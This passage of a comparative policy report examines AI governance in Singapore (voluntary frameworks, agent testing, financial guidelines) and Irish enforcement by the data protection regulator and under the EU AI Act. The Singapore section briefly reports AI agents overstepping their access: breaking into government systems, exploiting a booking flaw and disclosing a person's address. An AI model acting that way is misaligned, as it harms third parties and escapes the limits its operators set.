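The opposition still named that agency to run AI policy. Parliament was willing to break with tradition in choosing an agency, but not to place duties on developers. It also had alternatives to a basic act, since the TPP's proposals had included an AI development act and a bill on AI development and management. The tradition made a weak law respectable, and it probably helped a divided parliament settle on one of more than a dozen versions.

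The sector rules that ministries must write by January 2028 should show how much the tradition of keeping duties out of basic acts mattered. Ministries have the authority to impose duties, so if legislators left them out only because they didn't belong in a basic act, the sector rules should contain some. The financial rules are a good place to look first, because the financial regulator already inspects the firms that would have to comply.

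## Why does Singapore prefer testing and guidance to binding law?

Singapore has no general AI law, and unlike Taiwan it has set no deadline for new sector rules. Since 2019, the government has published guidance for companies, built tools for testing AI, and passed narrow laws against particular harms, such as deepfakes of election candidates. Ministers say they don't yet understand the risks of newer systems well enough to write general rules. They also want companies to see Singapore as a good place to develop and use AI, and heavy legal duties might deter some companies.

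These two motives are hard to separate because they mostly lead to the same policies. But a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since even some very simple duties, such as explaining what a chatbot can and cannot do, are still voluntary.

### Guidance since 2019

Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework in January 2019 and a fuller edition a year later. The framework advised companies that used AI to make decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, to explain those decisions and choose how closely a person should supervise the system. According to *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026), the government released AI Verify in 2022, a toolkit that helps companies check whether AI results are fair and robust.

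A framework for generative AI followed in May 2024, with new advice on reporting incidents and tracing AI-made content. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament that some risk can remain in these systems even after reasonable precautions. Also in 2024, the government designated a university research centre as the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for safety risks. The institute's work comes closest of these efforts to dealing with severe risks, but the institute has no legal power to stop a developer from releasing a model.

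On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, announced it to business and political leaders in Davos. Most of the harms it covers are ordinary ones, such as unauthorised payments and the theft of personal data (The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026)).

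Guidance is quick to produce and easy to revise, but companies are free to ignore it. Singapore had guidance on AI agents more than five months before Taiwan published its first risk classification for AI of any kind. The ministry invites companies to send in corrections and case studies.

### A refund agent under the 2026 framework

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out four parts to the guidance on AI agents, such as one that handles complaints and issues refunds for an online shop. The four parts are limiting the risks in advance, making people accountable, adding technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

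The shop would start by limiting what the agent can do. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes recommended limits such as giving an agent only the tools and data it needs and making it follow a fixed procedure. The refund agent could look up an order and return money to the original card, but it couldn't change a customer's bank details. If the shop capped refunds at S$50 each and 200 a day (invented numbers), a malfunction could cost it at most S$10,000 a day. The shop would also need a way to take the agent offline.

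Next, the shop would decide which refunds need a person's approval. MDDI (2026) told parliament in May that companies should not let agents take "high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review. Even a small refund is hard to recover once the customer has the money, but if a person had to approve every refund, the agent would save little work. The shop might instead require approval only above S$50 and hold smaller refunds for a day so that staff could cancel them. An employee who has approved 300 correct refunds may not read the next one carefully, a problem the ministry calls automation bias.

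The third part covers testing the agent before launch and restricting it to approved services. The shop could test the agent with fake complaints designed to trick it into paying people who never bought anything. The shop would also have to check how the agent reached each decision, because an agent could pay the right refund after opening another customer's file. Finally, the shop would train its staff and tell customers that they were dealing with an agent, what it could do and which data it could see.

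The shop could ignore all of this without breaking any AI law. It would still have a good reason to prevent mistaken refunds, because it would lose the money. It would have less reason to prevent wrongful refusals, since each one saves it money and many customers will give up. Voluntary guidance is weakest for errors like these, which benefit the company and harm someone else. A customer could sue under contract law, but few would over S$50.

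### How voluntary testing works

AI Verify combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its AI system, based on widely accepted principles such as fairness and transparency. The company can do the testing itself or hire someone else to do it. AI Verify doesn't set a pass mark, and the company can show its report to customers or keep it private.

IMDA, the government's media and digital agency, released a guide to testing agents on 14 October 2026. Under the guide, companies identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting the agent. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports three incidents that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave as reasons for such tests. One agent gained access to non-public information in an Australian government system. Another exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to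 remove someone from a waiting list, and a third gave a seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. The last two are ordinary harms, but the first is closer to the severe risk of agents that break into computer systems on their own.

The same day, the AI Verify Foundation, which develops the toolkit, accredited its first five testing firms. The foundation checks their technical ability, operations and finances, and accreditation lasts a year. Each firm is accredited only for certain kinds of testing, so one that is qualified to test chatbots may not be qualified to test a trading agent. As in financial auditing, the company being tested can choose its tester, and a tester that wants repeat business may hesitate to report problems.

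A failed test has no automatic consequence, so the company can fix the product, cancel it or launch it anyway. The result matters to outsiders only if a customer, a court or a sector regulator asks to see it, and only a large customer such as a bank is likely to insist.

In 2025, the foundation's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Such a market can therefore exist, but participant counts don't show how often the products failed or whether anyone delayed a launch as a result. Companies that volunteer for a pilot are also likely to be more careful than most.

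### Where Singapore does legislate

The government often points out that AI is already subject to many laws. The table lists four that are cited in MDDI (2025) and the ministry's later replies to parliament, and briefly describes how each can be applied to AI.

| Law | AI-related harm it can address | Written mainly for AI-made content? |
|---|---|---|
| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Fake or manipulated content showing candidates | Yes |
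| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Online abuse, including deepfakes of private individuals | No |
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Scams that use AI | No |
| Misinformation laws | False claims, whoever or whatever wrote them | No |
| Personal Data Protection Act | Misuse of personal data | No |
| Workplace Fairness Act (not yet in force in July 2026) | Discrimination by hiring software | No |

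The harm is often easy to see in these cases. A fake video can show a candidate saying something she never said, and a correction after polling day comes too late. Parliament could ban such videos without deciding how to test the model that made them. MPs also had a personal interest in the elections law, because the deepfakes would be of them.

Visibility doesn't explain the Workplace Fairness Act, though, because a job applicant seldom learns why software rejected her. Like the others, this law deals with a harmful result, whatever tool produced it. MDDI (2026) says that employers who use AI must still follow fair and merit-based practices. They have no general duty to test the software first.

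Singapore thus mostly legislates against harmful results and leaves precautions to guidance. This can work fairly well for ordinary harms, if victims notice them and can prove them. It works badly for severe risks. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, a law that applied only after the harm would come too late, and the developer would probably be abroad.

The online laws are also evidence against the simplest version of the structural power argument. They can impose duties on platforms owned by American technology companies, several of which have their regional headquarters in Singapore. The government was evidently willing to burden important investors when it cared enough about the harm. But deleting a video is a small burden for a platform compared with what an AI developer bears when it delays a model for safety tests.

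### What the ministry has told parliament

In July 2026, Alex Yeo, an MP, asked when a high-risk use of AI would warrant regulation. The ministry replied that this depends on how companies deploy the AI, what harm it may cause and whether existing measures are effective. It said the government will act in good time if those measures prove inadequate and it can design a suitable response, but it gave no threshold. Yeo also asked whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions on matters such as employment, and it didn't answer directly.

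In its reply, the ministry said that guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. On this view, guidance may be a step towards a law. The ministry gave the elections law as an example of acting when existing measures fell short.

In August, an MP asked whether rules would become mandatory for agents that make important decisions without human review, and MDDI (2026) referred him to the July answer. In September, another MP asked about compulsory disclosures for chatbots in sensitive areas such as healthcare and services for children. MDDI (2026) called IMDA's chatbot guidelines a "voluntary baseline" and repeated the factors from July.

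Ministers faced more pressure in October, after Australia revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health database. CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) suggests that policy may change. A day later, a senior minister of state told parliament, "We are reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks" (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). The ministry had used the same words in October 2025, which suggests that either the review is slow or the sentence has become a stock reply.

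The government has at least become more specific about what it might do. One MP proposed a registry where companies could verify an AI agent's identity and permissions. On 4 November, Jasmin Lau, another senior minister of state, said the government would work with industry first and then consider whether Singapore needed a national registry (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)). The government's technology agency is already building an internal register of public bodies' agents and the officials responsible for each one.

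Ministers have also begun to discuss AI as they would a dangerous industry. In September, Teo compared it with civil aviation, where thousands of standards and regulations keep passengers safe, and said that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. Many aviation rules are binding, so the comparison implies that AI will eventually need more than guidance. But none of these statements commits the government to a new duty for AI companies, or to a date.

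### Finance goes furthest

The financial sector is closest to having binding AI rules. On 7 October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), firms must assign clear responsibility for AI and manage its risks from development through use, and they have until 7 October 2027 to prepare. A firm doesn't commit an offence by departing from MAS guidelines, but MAS can consider this when judging how well the firm manages risk.

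If a bank ran the refund agent, it would be accountable for the agent's mistakes even if another company had built it (CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026)). As in Israel, the supplier would face pressure through its contract with the bank. The online shop has no financial supervisor, so the same agent could operate there with far fewer checks.

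In July, MAS also published a white paper with banks and fintech firms on checkpoints that verify and record what an AI agent plans to do before it acts. Companies have tried these checkpoints on tasks such as payments and compliance reviews. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

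### Who writes the guidance?

Technology companies have taken part in Singapore's AI governance from the start. The government's advisory council on AI ethics, formed in 2018, included people from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba, as well as consumer advocates. Google, Microsoft and IBM were also among the founding premier members of the AI Verify Foundation, alongside IMDA, and those members help set its direction.

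The more recent work also depends heavily on companies. IMDA took feedback on the January framework from government agencies and private organisations, and consulted more than 20 industry participants on its testing guide. Google is helping public agencies test agents in isolated environments, according to *Use AI to fight AI threats as part of Singapore's multi-layered approach* (Chee, 2026). Google is also studying with IMDA, GoDaddy, Infoblox and Cloudflare whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. MAS calls its system of checkpoints "industry-developed".

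A regulator that wants to know how agents fail has to talk to the people who build them, so none of this proves capture. But it does mean that companies influence which risks seem important and which precautions seem reasonable. The Workplace Fairness Act, by contrast, grew out of a committee of government, employers and unions, the kind of bargaining that Katzenstein described in small European states. Unions and consumer groups have a much smaller visible part in the guidance on agents, so it looks less like negotiated adjustment.

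Some companies have reason to want stricter rules. When the January framework came out, the ministry quoted praise from April Chin, co-chief executive of the testing firm Resaro. In October, Resaro became one of the first five firms to gain accreditation. Resaro may well deserve the accreditation, but guidance that recommends testing also brings it customers, and a law that required testing would bring it more. As the testing business grows, companies in Singapore could lobby for stricter rules.

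IMDA's role may matter more than who sits on its committees. The agency both regulates and develops the media and communications sector. When Ng introduced the October measures, he said the aim was "to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence". An official who measures success by adoption will probably worry about rules that slow it, even if no company complains.

### Protecting a hub or avoiding a bad law?

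Singapore openly links AI safety with its business ambitions. Teo has said that trust is core to a vibrant AI hub, and eWeek's *Singapore Businesses Face Growing Risks as AI Goes Off Script* makes a similar point about the country's pitch to investors. The government's 2026 budget measures combined guidance on AI with tax breaks and grants for companies that adopt it (Conventus Law). A National AI Council, announced in February, oversees plans to transform manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare with AI (Haylock, in *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*). Voluntary testing suits this strategy because it gives careful companies something to show their customers without imposing new costs on the others.

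The government's own explanation is that it can't yet write a good law. In February 2026, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, an MP asked about compulsory content filters. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. In July, Teo said the risks of AI agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

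Experience abroad gives this argument some support. The EU had to postpone its rules on high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one. But Chee (2026) notes in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in AI harms?* that many saw the change as a response to industry complaints and federal pressure. Colorado's experience therefore shows that early laws can be hard to keep in force, but not that they are badly designed.

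Singapore sometimes legislates before a technology has matured. In July 2026, the law minister, Edwin Tong, said the country no longer writes laws only for today's technologies, and gave rules on fake news and cybercrime as examples (CNA's *Singapore laws must keep pace with technologies yet to be invented* (2026)). The government could argue that a ban on scams is easier to write in general terms than a duty to test AI agents, because the ban can apply whatever software the criminal uses. This argument seems right for detailed testing rules.

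This explanation is less convincing for the chatbot guidelines. A company needs no new testing standard to tell people that they are talking to a machine, or to list the safeguards it already uses. The EU has required chatbot providers to make the first disclosure since August 2026, and Israel's privacy authority calls for a similar one in its AI guidance. Singapore might still think that the harm is too small to justify a law, or that companies will follow the guidelines without one. A wish to spare businesses even minor duties would also explain the choice, and the hub reading seems stronger here.

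For severe risks, Singapore's lack of influence over foreign developers probably matters more than either reading. Teo notes that malicious users can download openly available models and run them without a company's safeguards. Singapore also depends on American developers for the most capable models. In July, an MP asked how the country would keep its access after a US order barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI (2026) agreed that access to frontier models was helpful for uses such as advanced research. A government worried about losing access to these models is in a weak position to demand safety tests from their developers.

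Singapore has asked frontier developers for transparency and early warnings (AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026)), and in September it proposed a UN convention on AI safety. It seems more willing to support common rules abroad than to impose its own at home, which fits its argument that no country can manage these risks alone. Common rules would also suit a business hub, because a company can't avoid a rule by leaving Singapore if the same rule applies everywhere else.

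## How has Ireland policed the tech companies it hosts?

EU law sets Ireland's AI rules, so any leniency towards technology companies should show mainly in enforcement. Ireland's longest enforcement record is in data protection. Since May 2018, its Data Protection Commission (DPC) has applied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, to Meta, Google, TikTok, LinkedIn and other companies with their main EU base there. The DPC has fined large technology companies more than €4.4 billion but collected less than €18 million from them.

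The Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles cases slowly, and until 2023 other European regulators often had to push it towards tougher decisions. But it has been about as slow with Irish universities and hospitals, where the state has no significant corporation tax to protect. The cases all concern ordinary harms, such as using people's data for advertising without a valid legal reason, and none deals with severe risks from advanced AI models.

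### From complaint to fine

Suppose a woman in Germany believes that a social network based in Dublin is using her data unlawfully. She can complain to a German regulator, which passes the case to the company's lead authority, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The DPC may first try to settle the complaint. If that fails, it can open a formal inquiry. It can also open one without a complaint.

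Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) gathers evidence, writes provisional findings and lets the company respond. It then sends a draft decision to the other national regulators concerned, who have four weeks to object. According to the DPC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it must either change its draft to meet a well-reasoned objection or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national regulators sit. The DPC must follow the Board's ruling when it issues the final decision and sets any fine.

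Regulators settle some disagreements before they reach the Board. In 2025, one regulator objected to the DPC's draft decision about Microsoft, which had deleted a user's files after the user asked for a copy of their data. The DPC revised the draft until every regulator accepted it. It reprimanded Microsoft and ordered it to clarify its policies, but did not fine it.

When Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) fines a company, the company owes nothing until an Irish court confirms the fine. According to the DPC's *Fines* page, if the company doesn't appeal, the DPC asks the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the DPC can't collect anything until the appeal is over.

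### What the other regulators changed

The table shows the fines above €200 million on the DPC's list of 20 April 2026. The last column shows how the Board changed the DPC's draft, if the case reached the Board.

| Company and subject | Inquiry opened | Decision | Fine | Change by the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: telling users how it uses their data | 2018 | August 2021 | €225 million | Raised the fine; the draft proposed €30–50 million |
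| Instagram: children's data | 2020 | September 2022 | €405 million | Added a breach |
| Facebook: data scraped from profiles | 2021 | November 2022 | €265 million | None |
| Facebook and Instagram: personalised advertising | 2018 | December 2022 | €390 million | Added a breach and raised the fines |
| Meta: data transfers to the United States | 2020 | May 2023 | €1,200 million | Required a fine; the draft had none |
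| TikTok: children's data | 2021 | September 2023 | €345 million | Added a breach |
| LinkedIn: targeted advertising | 2018 | October 2024 | €310 million | None |
| Meta: 2018 data breach | 2018 | December 2024 | €251 million | None |
| TikTok: data transfers to China | 2021 | April 2025 | €530 million | None |

The Board settled disputes over five of these nine decisions, and made the Irish result tougher each time. It did the same with two much smaller fines, on Twitter in 2020 and WhatsApp in January 2023. In the case about transfers to the United States, the DPC thought an order to stop them was enough. The Board disagreed, which led to the largest GDPR fine so far. That fine and the increase for WhatsApp in 2021 add up to almost €1.4 billion. So without other regulators' objections, the DPC would have levied about a third less by April 2026.

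The DPC has also gone to court to limit what the Board can order it to do. In December 2022, the Board told it to open new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used especially sensitive data. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board didn't have the power to order new investigations, but the EU's General Court rejected that argument in January 2025. The DPC may have sued to protect Meta, or because it already had too many inquiries and wanted to choose its own.

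The DPC did not refer any of its 2024 or 2025 fines to the Board. It may have become stricter or learned what the Board would accept. Either way, the clearest evidence of Irish leniency is more than three years old.

Meta and its subsidiaries received 71 percent of the total on the April list, TikTok 22 percent and LinkedIn 8 percent. Apple, one of the state's three largest taxpayers, isn't on the list, and Microsoft, another of the three, appears only as the owner of LinkedIn. This roughly fits a regulator that went easy on the biggest taxpayers, but Meta and TikTok would probably attract more cases than Apple anywhere, because they make their money from advertising based on personal data, while Apple mostly sells devices.

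### Why the money hasn't arrived

By April 2026, the DPC had collected about €20 million of the €4.04 billion in fines it had imposed. Meta paid €17 million of this for a 2022 decision about Facebook, and Twitter paid €450,000. The rest came mostly from public bodies, banks and small organisations. Every fine in the table was under appeal. The September 2026 fine on Google has since raised the total imposed to about €4.5 billion, of which barely €20 million has been paid, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

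The DPC says the law stops it from collecting fines while a company appeals, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026). That is true, and the DPC would gain nothing by delaying, since the money goes to the Irish treasury. Digital Watch's *Billions in data protection fines remain unpaid* reports that several appeals have also been waiting for an EU court to rule in a case brought by WhatsApp. But Ireland's own Data Protection Act requires a court to confirm the fines, so the Irish parliament could look for ways to speed up that step.

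TikTok's case shows how much a company can gain by appealing. In April 2025, the DPC fined it €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China, and told it to comply within six months or suspend the transfers. TikTok asked the High Court to put these orders on hold, arguing that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The High Court granted the request in November, over the DPC's objection. RTÉ reports that the court thought the risk to users was limited and temporary, while the harm to TikTok was nearly impossible to quantify. In April 2026, the Supreme Court agreed that the transfers could continue until the High Court had ruled on the appeal.

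The High Court rejected most of TikTok's appeal that June. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the court upheld the breaches but found that the DPC had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law. The DPC had also failed to explain why TikTok's new privacy measures didn't justify a milder order. The judge therefore sent the corrective orders back to the DPC. The €530 million fine stood, according to The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*.

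This supports the DPC's claim that it has to work carefully because companies with expensive lawyers will challenge every step. So does a case in Luxembourg, where a court set aside a €746 million fine on Amazon and returned the case to the regulator, according to CMS (2026), a law firm that tracks GDPR fines. But careful procedure can't explain why the DPC's earlier drafts proposed such low fines.

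### How long cases take

The DPC fined Google €403 million in September 2026 over its use of location data. The investigation began in 2020, according to the Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026), and the complaints behind it go back to 2018. The two Meta inquiries that ended in December 2024 had also taken about six years.

One Meta user's request has taken even longer. In 2018, the user asked the company for information that its ordinary download tools left out, and Meta refused. The DPC sent Meta its provisional findings in October 2025. Two months later, before the DPC had reached a decision, Meta challenged those findings in court.

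Irish public bodies have waited just as long for DPC decisions. The University of Limerick reported a series of data breaches between November 2018 and January 2020, and the DPC fined it €98,000 in December 2025. In October 2019, the DPC began investigating a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its inquiry reports in March 2021, then took more than four and a half years to produce a draft decision.

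If fear of losing investment caused the delays, these cases should have moved faster. The technology cases may have used up the staff who would have handled them, but that would still be a shortage of capacity. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and a budget of €29.12 million for the year. It received 16,160 new cases, 45 percent more than in 2024, and says many people now use AI to write longer and more complicated complaints. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of the year.

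The backlog appears to be shrinking. MLex's *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says* reports that one of the commissioners said the Google case should finish by the end of 2026, and it did.

### Cases about AI training

The DPC has acted much faster on AI. In June 2024, it asked Meta to pause a plan to train AI models on European users' public posts, and Meta agreed. That August, for the first time, it used an emergency power to seek a court order, asking the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, the platform's chatbot. X quickly agreed to stop using posts collected between May and August 2024, and in September it made the promise permanent. The DPC then dropped the case, so no judge decided whether the training had been legal, and X paid no fine.

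The DPC also asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position on AI training, which the Board published in December 2024. Meta began training on public posts in May 2025, after improving its notices to users and making it easier for them to object, and the DPC didn't stop it. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had complained in 2024 that Meta should ask for users' consent instead of leaving them to object. The DPC decided one of noyb's complaints on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists the case as lost. Meta had been training on the data for almost ten months by then, so even a decision in noyb's favor would have come too late to prevent much of the training.

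X is still under investigation. In April 2025, the DPC opened an inquiry on its own initiative into the use of public posts to develop Grok. It was still gathering information at the end of the year. In February 2026, it opened another inquiry into Grok's creation of sexualised images of real people, including children. Neither inquiry had led to a fine as of the DPC's April 2026 list.

The latest interventions have been informal. In November 2026, X stopped training AI on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which cites Politico. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, describes similar talks with several large companies. These companies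 had planned to train models on private emails and messages that users let their AI agents read. The people who wrote to those users would probably never have known. The DPC told the companies that this would break the law, and they promised not to do it.

A developer can't easily remove what a model has learned from private messages, so a promise made before training protects people better than a fine six years later. The companies also gave up something they had wanted to do, which is some evidence against regulatory capture. But outsiders can't check the promises, because the DPC didn't name the companies or publish the terms.

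These promises come from regular contact between the Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the companies. In 2025, the DPC recorded 352 supervisory contacts directly related to multinational technology companies, 200 of which it started. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers this kind of work on AI from 2021 to 2025 and presents it as a model with its own benefits. This work probably prevents some harm, but it also brings the regulator close to the companies, which critics distrust.

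### A commissioner from Meta

In September 2025, the Irish government announced that Niamh Sweeney would become the third data protection commissioner. Sweeney had spent more than six years at Meta, first as head of public policy for Facebook in Ireland and then as WhatsApp's director of public policy for Europe. The privacy group noyb called the Data Protection Commission "notoriously pro-business" and said the government no longer even pretended to care about enforcing EU law. At a conference in 2026, noyb's co-founder, Max Schrems, called it "mind-blowing" that a former Meta lobbyist had joined the regulator. Sweeney addressed the criticism at the conference the next day, according to IAPP's *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (2026).

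The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission that Ireland had not done enough to make the selection for a Data Protection Commission appointment independent and impartial (Law Society of Ireland, *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment*, 2025). The interview panel had included a lawyer who once worked for big technology companies, and another candidate officially complained about this (Irish Examiner, *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission*). The Department of Justice said it was "fully satisfied" with the appointment. The European Commission replied that it had no power over such appointments, according to RTÉ.

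Sweeney started in October 2025, after every decision in the table, so the appointment can't explain the DPC's earlier record. The decision on noyb's AI complaint also reveals little about Sweeney's influence, since the DPC had sent out a preliminary draft by April 2025. The open cases against Meta will be a better test, particularly if the DPC says whether Sweeney takes part in them. For now, the appointment is better evidence about the government, which was willing to choose someone from a company that has fought the DPC in court for years.

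Critics also object to how the DPC closes complaints. Of the 208 cross-border complaints it concluded in 2025, 163 ended in what the law calls an amicable resolution, and only six led to a decision. A settlement may suit someone who just wants a copy of their data, but it does nothing for other users with the same problem. Eko's *Ireland's data protection regulator caught trying to bury GDPR complaint for Meta* (2026) describes a Norwegian who complained about Meta in 2024. In April 2026, the DPC asked them to consider settling, and they refused. This is one case reported by a campaign group, so it can't show how often people feel pressed to settle.

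noyb, one of the DPC's critics, took it to court for allegedly failing to investigate parts of noyb's complaints against Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But noyb withdrew the case in January 2025 and agreed to pay some of the DPC's costs.

### The Apple tax case

Tax provides the clearest sign of dependence in the Irish government's own conduct. In August 2016, the European Commission found that Irish tax rulings had given Apple an illegal advantage by letting it assign most of its European profits to head offices that, in the Commission's view, existed only on paper. It ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax, plus interest.

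Ireland joined Apple in fighting the order. They won at the EU's General Court in 2020, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in September 2024, and Ireland had to keep the money. The money equalled about 12 percent of the state's total spending in 2025.

Turning down that much money makes sense if a government is thinking about future payments. With the €5.5 billion a year assumed earlier for one large technology group, €13 billion is less than two and a half years' tax. If fighting the order kept Apple in Ireland for three more years, it would have been worth more to the budget than the back tax. (Apple was probably paying much less in 2016, so the government would have had to look further ahead.)

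The government gave different reasons, saying that it had not given Apple special treatment and that the European Commission was interfering in national tax policy. Other countries' behaviour makes this fairly believable. The Netherlands and Luxembourg fought similar orders over Starbucks and Fiat, although only tens of millions of euros were at stake in each case, so they may have wanted to defend their tax rulings in general. But both countries also attract multinationals with favourable tax treatment, so their cases don't rule out a fear of losing investment.

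Apple didn't leave after Ireland lost the case, and it remains one of the country's largest taxpayers, so the risk of its leaving may always have been small. Ireland's supporters could answer that Apple stayed partly because the government had fought for it, and no one can know what Apple would have done without the appeal.

### Leniency or slowness?

The DPC points to its fines as proof that it is not lenient, and they are large by European standards. The €4.04 billion it had levied by April 2026 is about two-thirds of the €6.11 billion that CMS counts for all of Europe. In 2025 alone, it imposed 46 percent of the €1.15 billion in fines reported in MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. But Ireland hosts many of the largest companies, so even a fairly lenient Irish regulator could impose most of Europe's big fines.

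Comparing Ireland with another host country would be more useful. The Dutch regulator, which is the lead authority for Uber, has fined the company three times. *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch, puts the latest fine at nearly €825 million. Only one Irish fine is larger. The Dutch economy depends far less on Uber than Ireland's does on American technology companies, so this could mean that less dependent hosts are tougher, though the comparison may show very little because it involves only one company and a different kind of breach.

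The DPC's draft decisions are better evidence of whether it was lenient or just slow. Overwork would make a regulator send its drafts late, but wouldn't lead it to propose low fines. Between 2020 and 2023, the DPC sent drafts late and proposed low fines. Some of the low proposals reflected real legal disagreements, for example over whether Meta could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising. The DPC can also be lenient with bodies outside the tech sector. It fined a Dublin education authority much less than its draft had proposed, because the authority accepted the findings and apologised. A general preference for cooperation would explain part of the pattern, though probably not the DPC's proposal to impose no fine for the transfers to the United States.

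The DPC has opened inquiries into TikTok and X on its own initiative, and it fought TikTok's attempt to delay its orders. If dependence were the cause, the DPC should also have avoided starting cases against these companies. Chapter-by-chapter comparisons of complaints received, time taken and fines proposed for each company would be better evidence, showing, for instance, whether complaints about Apple and Microsoft fail more often than similar ones about Meta. According to a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, even the European Commission lacked the figures it needed to monitor Ireland's handling of cross-border cases.

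The government sets the DPC's budget, so slowness can be a political choice. The DPC's 2025 budget was less than 0.1% of that year's corporation tax. It rose by about €1 million from 2024, while new cases rose by almost half. The DPC has asked for €10 million more to hire staff, a small sum for a state that ran a surplus of several billion euros in 2025.

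## How does Ireland enforce the EU AI Act?

Ireland divides enforcement of the EU AI Act among 15 existing authorities, such as the central bank, the medicines regulator and the railway regulator. A new body, the AI Office of Ireland, coordinates them. In most sectors, an independent adjudicator decides whether a company has broken the rules and sets the fine, which takes effect only after the High Court confirms it.

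These authorities deal with ordinary harms from AI products. The European Commission handles severe risks from advanced models, and since July 2026 it has also supervised many of the AI products that Ireland's largest technology companies sell. Ireland therefore has less power over those companies under the EU AI Act than under data protection law. The Irish system started on 31 July 2026, so for now its design is better evidence of Ireland's approach than its results are.

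### From a list of regulators to a law

The government decided in March 2025 to use existing regulators instead of creating a single AI regulator. It named the first authorities that July, a few days before the EU deadline, and all 15 by September, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI office to be central authority for EU act* (2025). Most member states were slower, judging by the Commission's list of contact points, so the government could have delayed too if it had wanted to shelter its technology sector.

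Naming regulators required little of the government, though, because they still needed a statute to give them enforcement powers. The government published an outline of the statute in February 2026. A parliamentary committee held hearings on four days between February and May. It also invited the public to comment on the role of the AI Office of Ireland, the effects on businesses and workers, and safeguards for people's rights.

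The government published its bill on 19 June, before the committee had reported. The parliamentary library's guide for members, Lynch and Davis's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), came out four days later. The library had planned to compare Ireland's system in detail with those of other member states but ran out of time. Lynch and Davis found no published analysis of the bill's likely effects.

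The lower house passed the bill on 30 June, and the president signed it on 21 July. Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) notes that parliament made no amendments, which the law firm calls somewhat unusual. The speed has a fairly innocent explanation, since more of the EU AI Act was due to apply on 2 August and Ireland had just taken over the EU Council presidency.

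Companies, regulators and campaigners could therefore influence the text only before June. The bill dropped two provisions that were in the outline. One would have let regulators charge a levy on the companies they supervise. The other gave small companies priority in regulatory sandboxes, which the EU AI Act still requires. Any regulated company would welcome the removal of the levy, but start-ups had reason to dislike losing priority in the sandboxes, so together the changes don't clearly favour industry.

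Dropping the levy also has a drawback. According to Matheson, the minister confirmed that the regulators would pay for AI supervision out of their existing budgets. A railway regulator, for example, will have to pay AI specialists from the same budget as its safety inspectors.

### Fifteen authorities and a coordinator

Each authority oversees AI in its own field. For example, the Central Bank of Ireland covers financial firms, and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, covers audiovisual services. Under the Irish Act, 11 of the 15 authorities can send a case to an adjudicator. The Central Bank and the consumer protection commission use their own procedures for fines instead. The other two authorities are government ministers.

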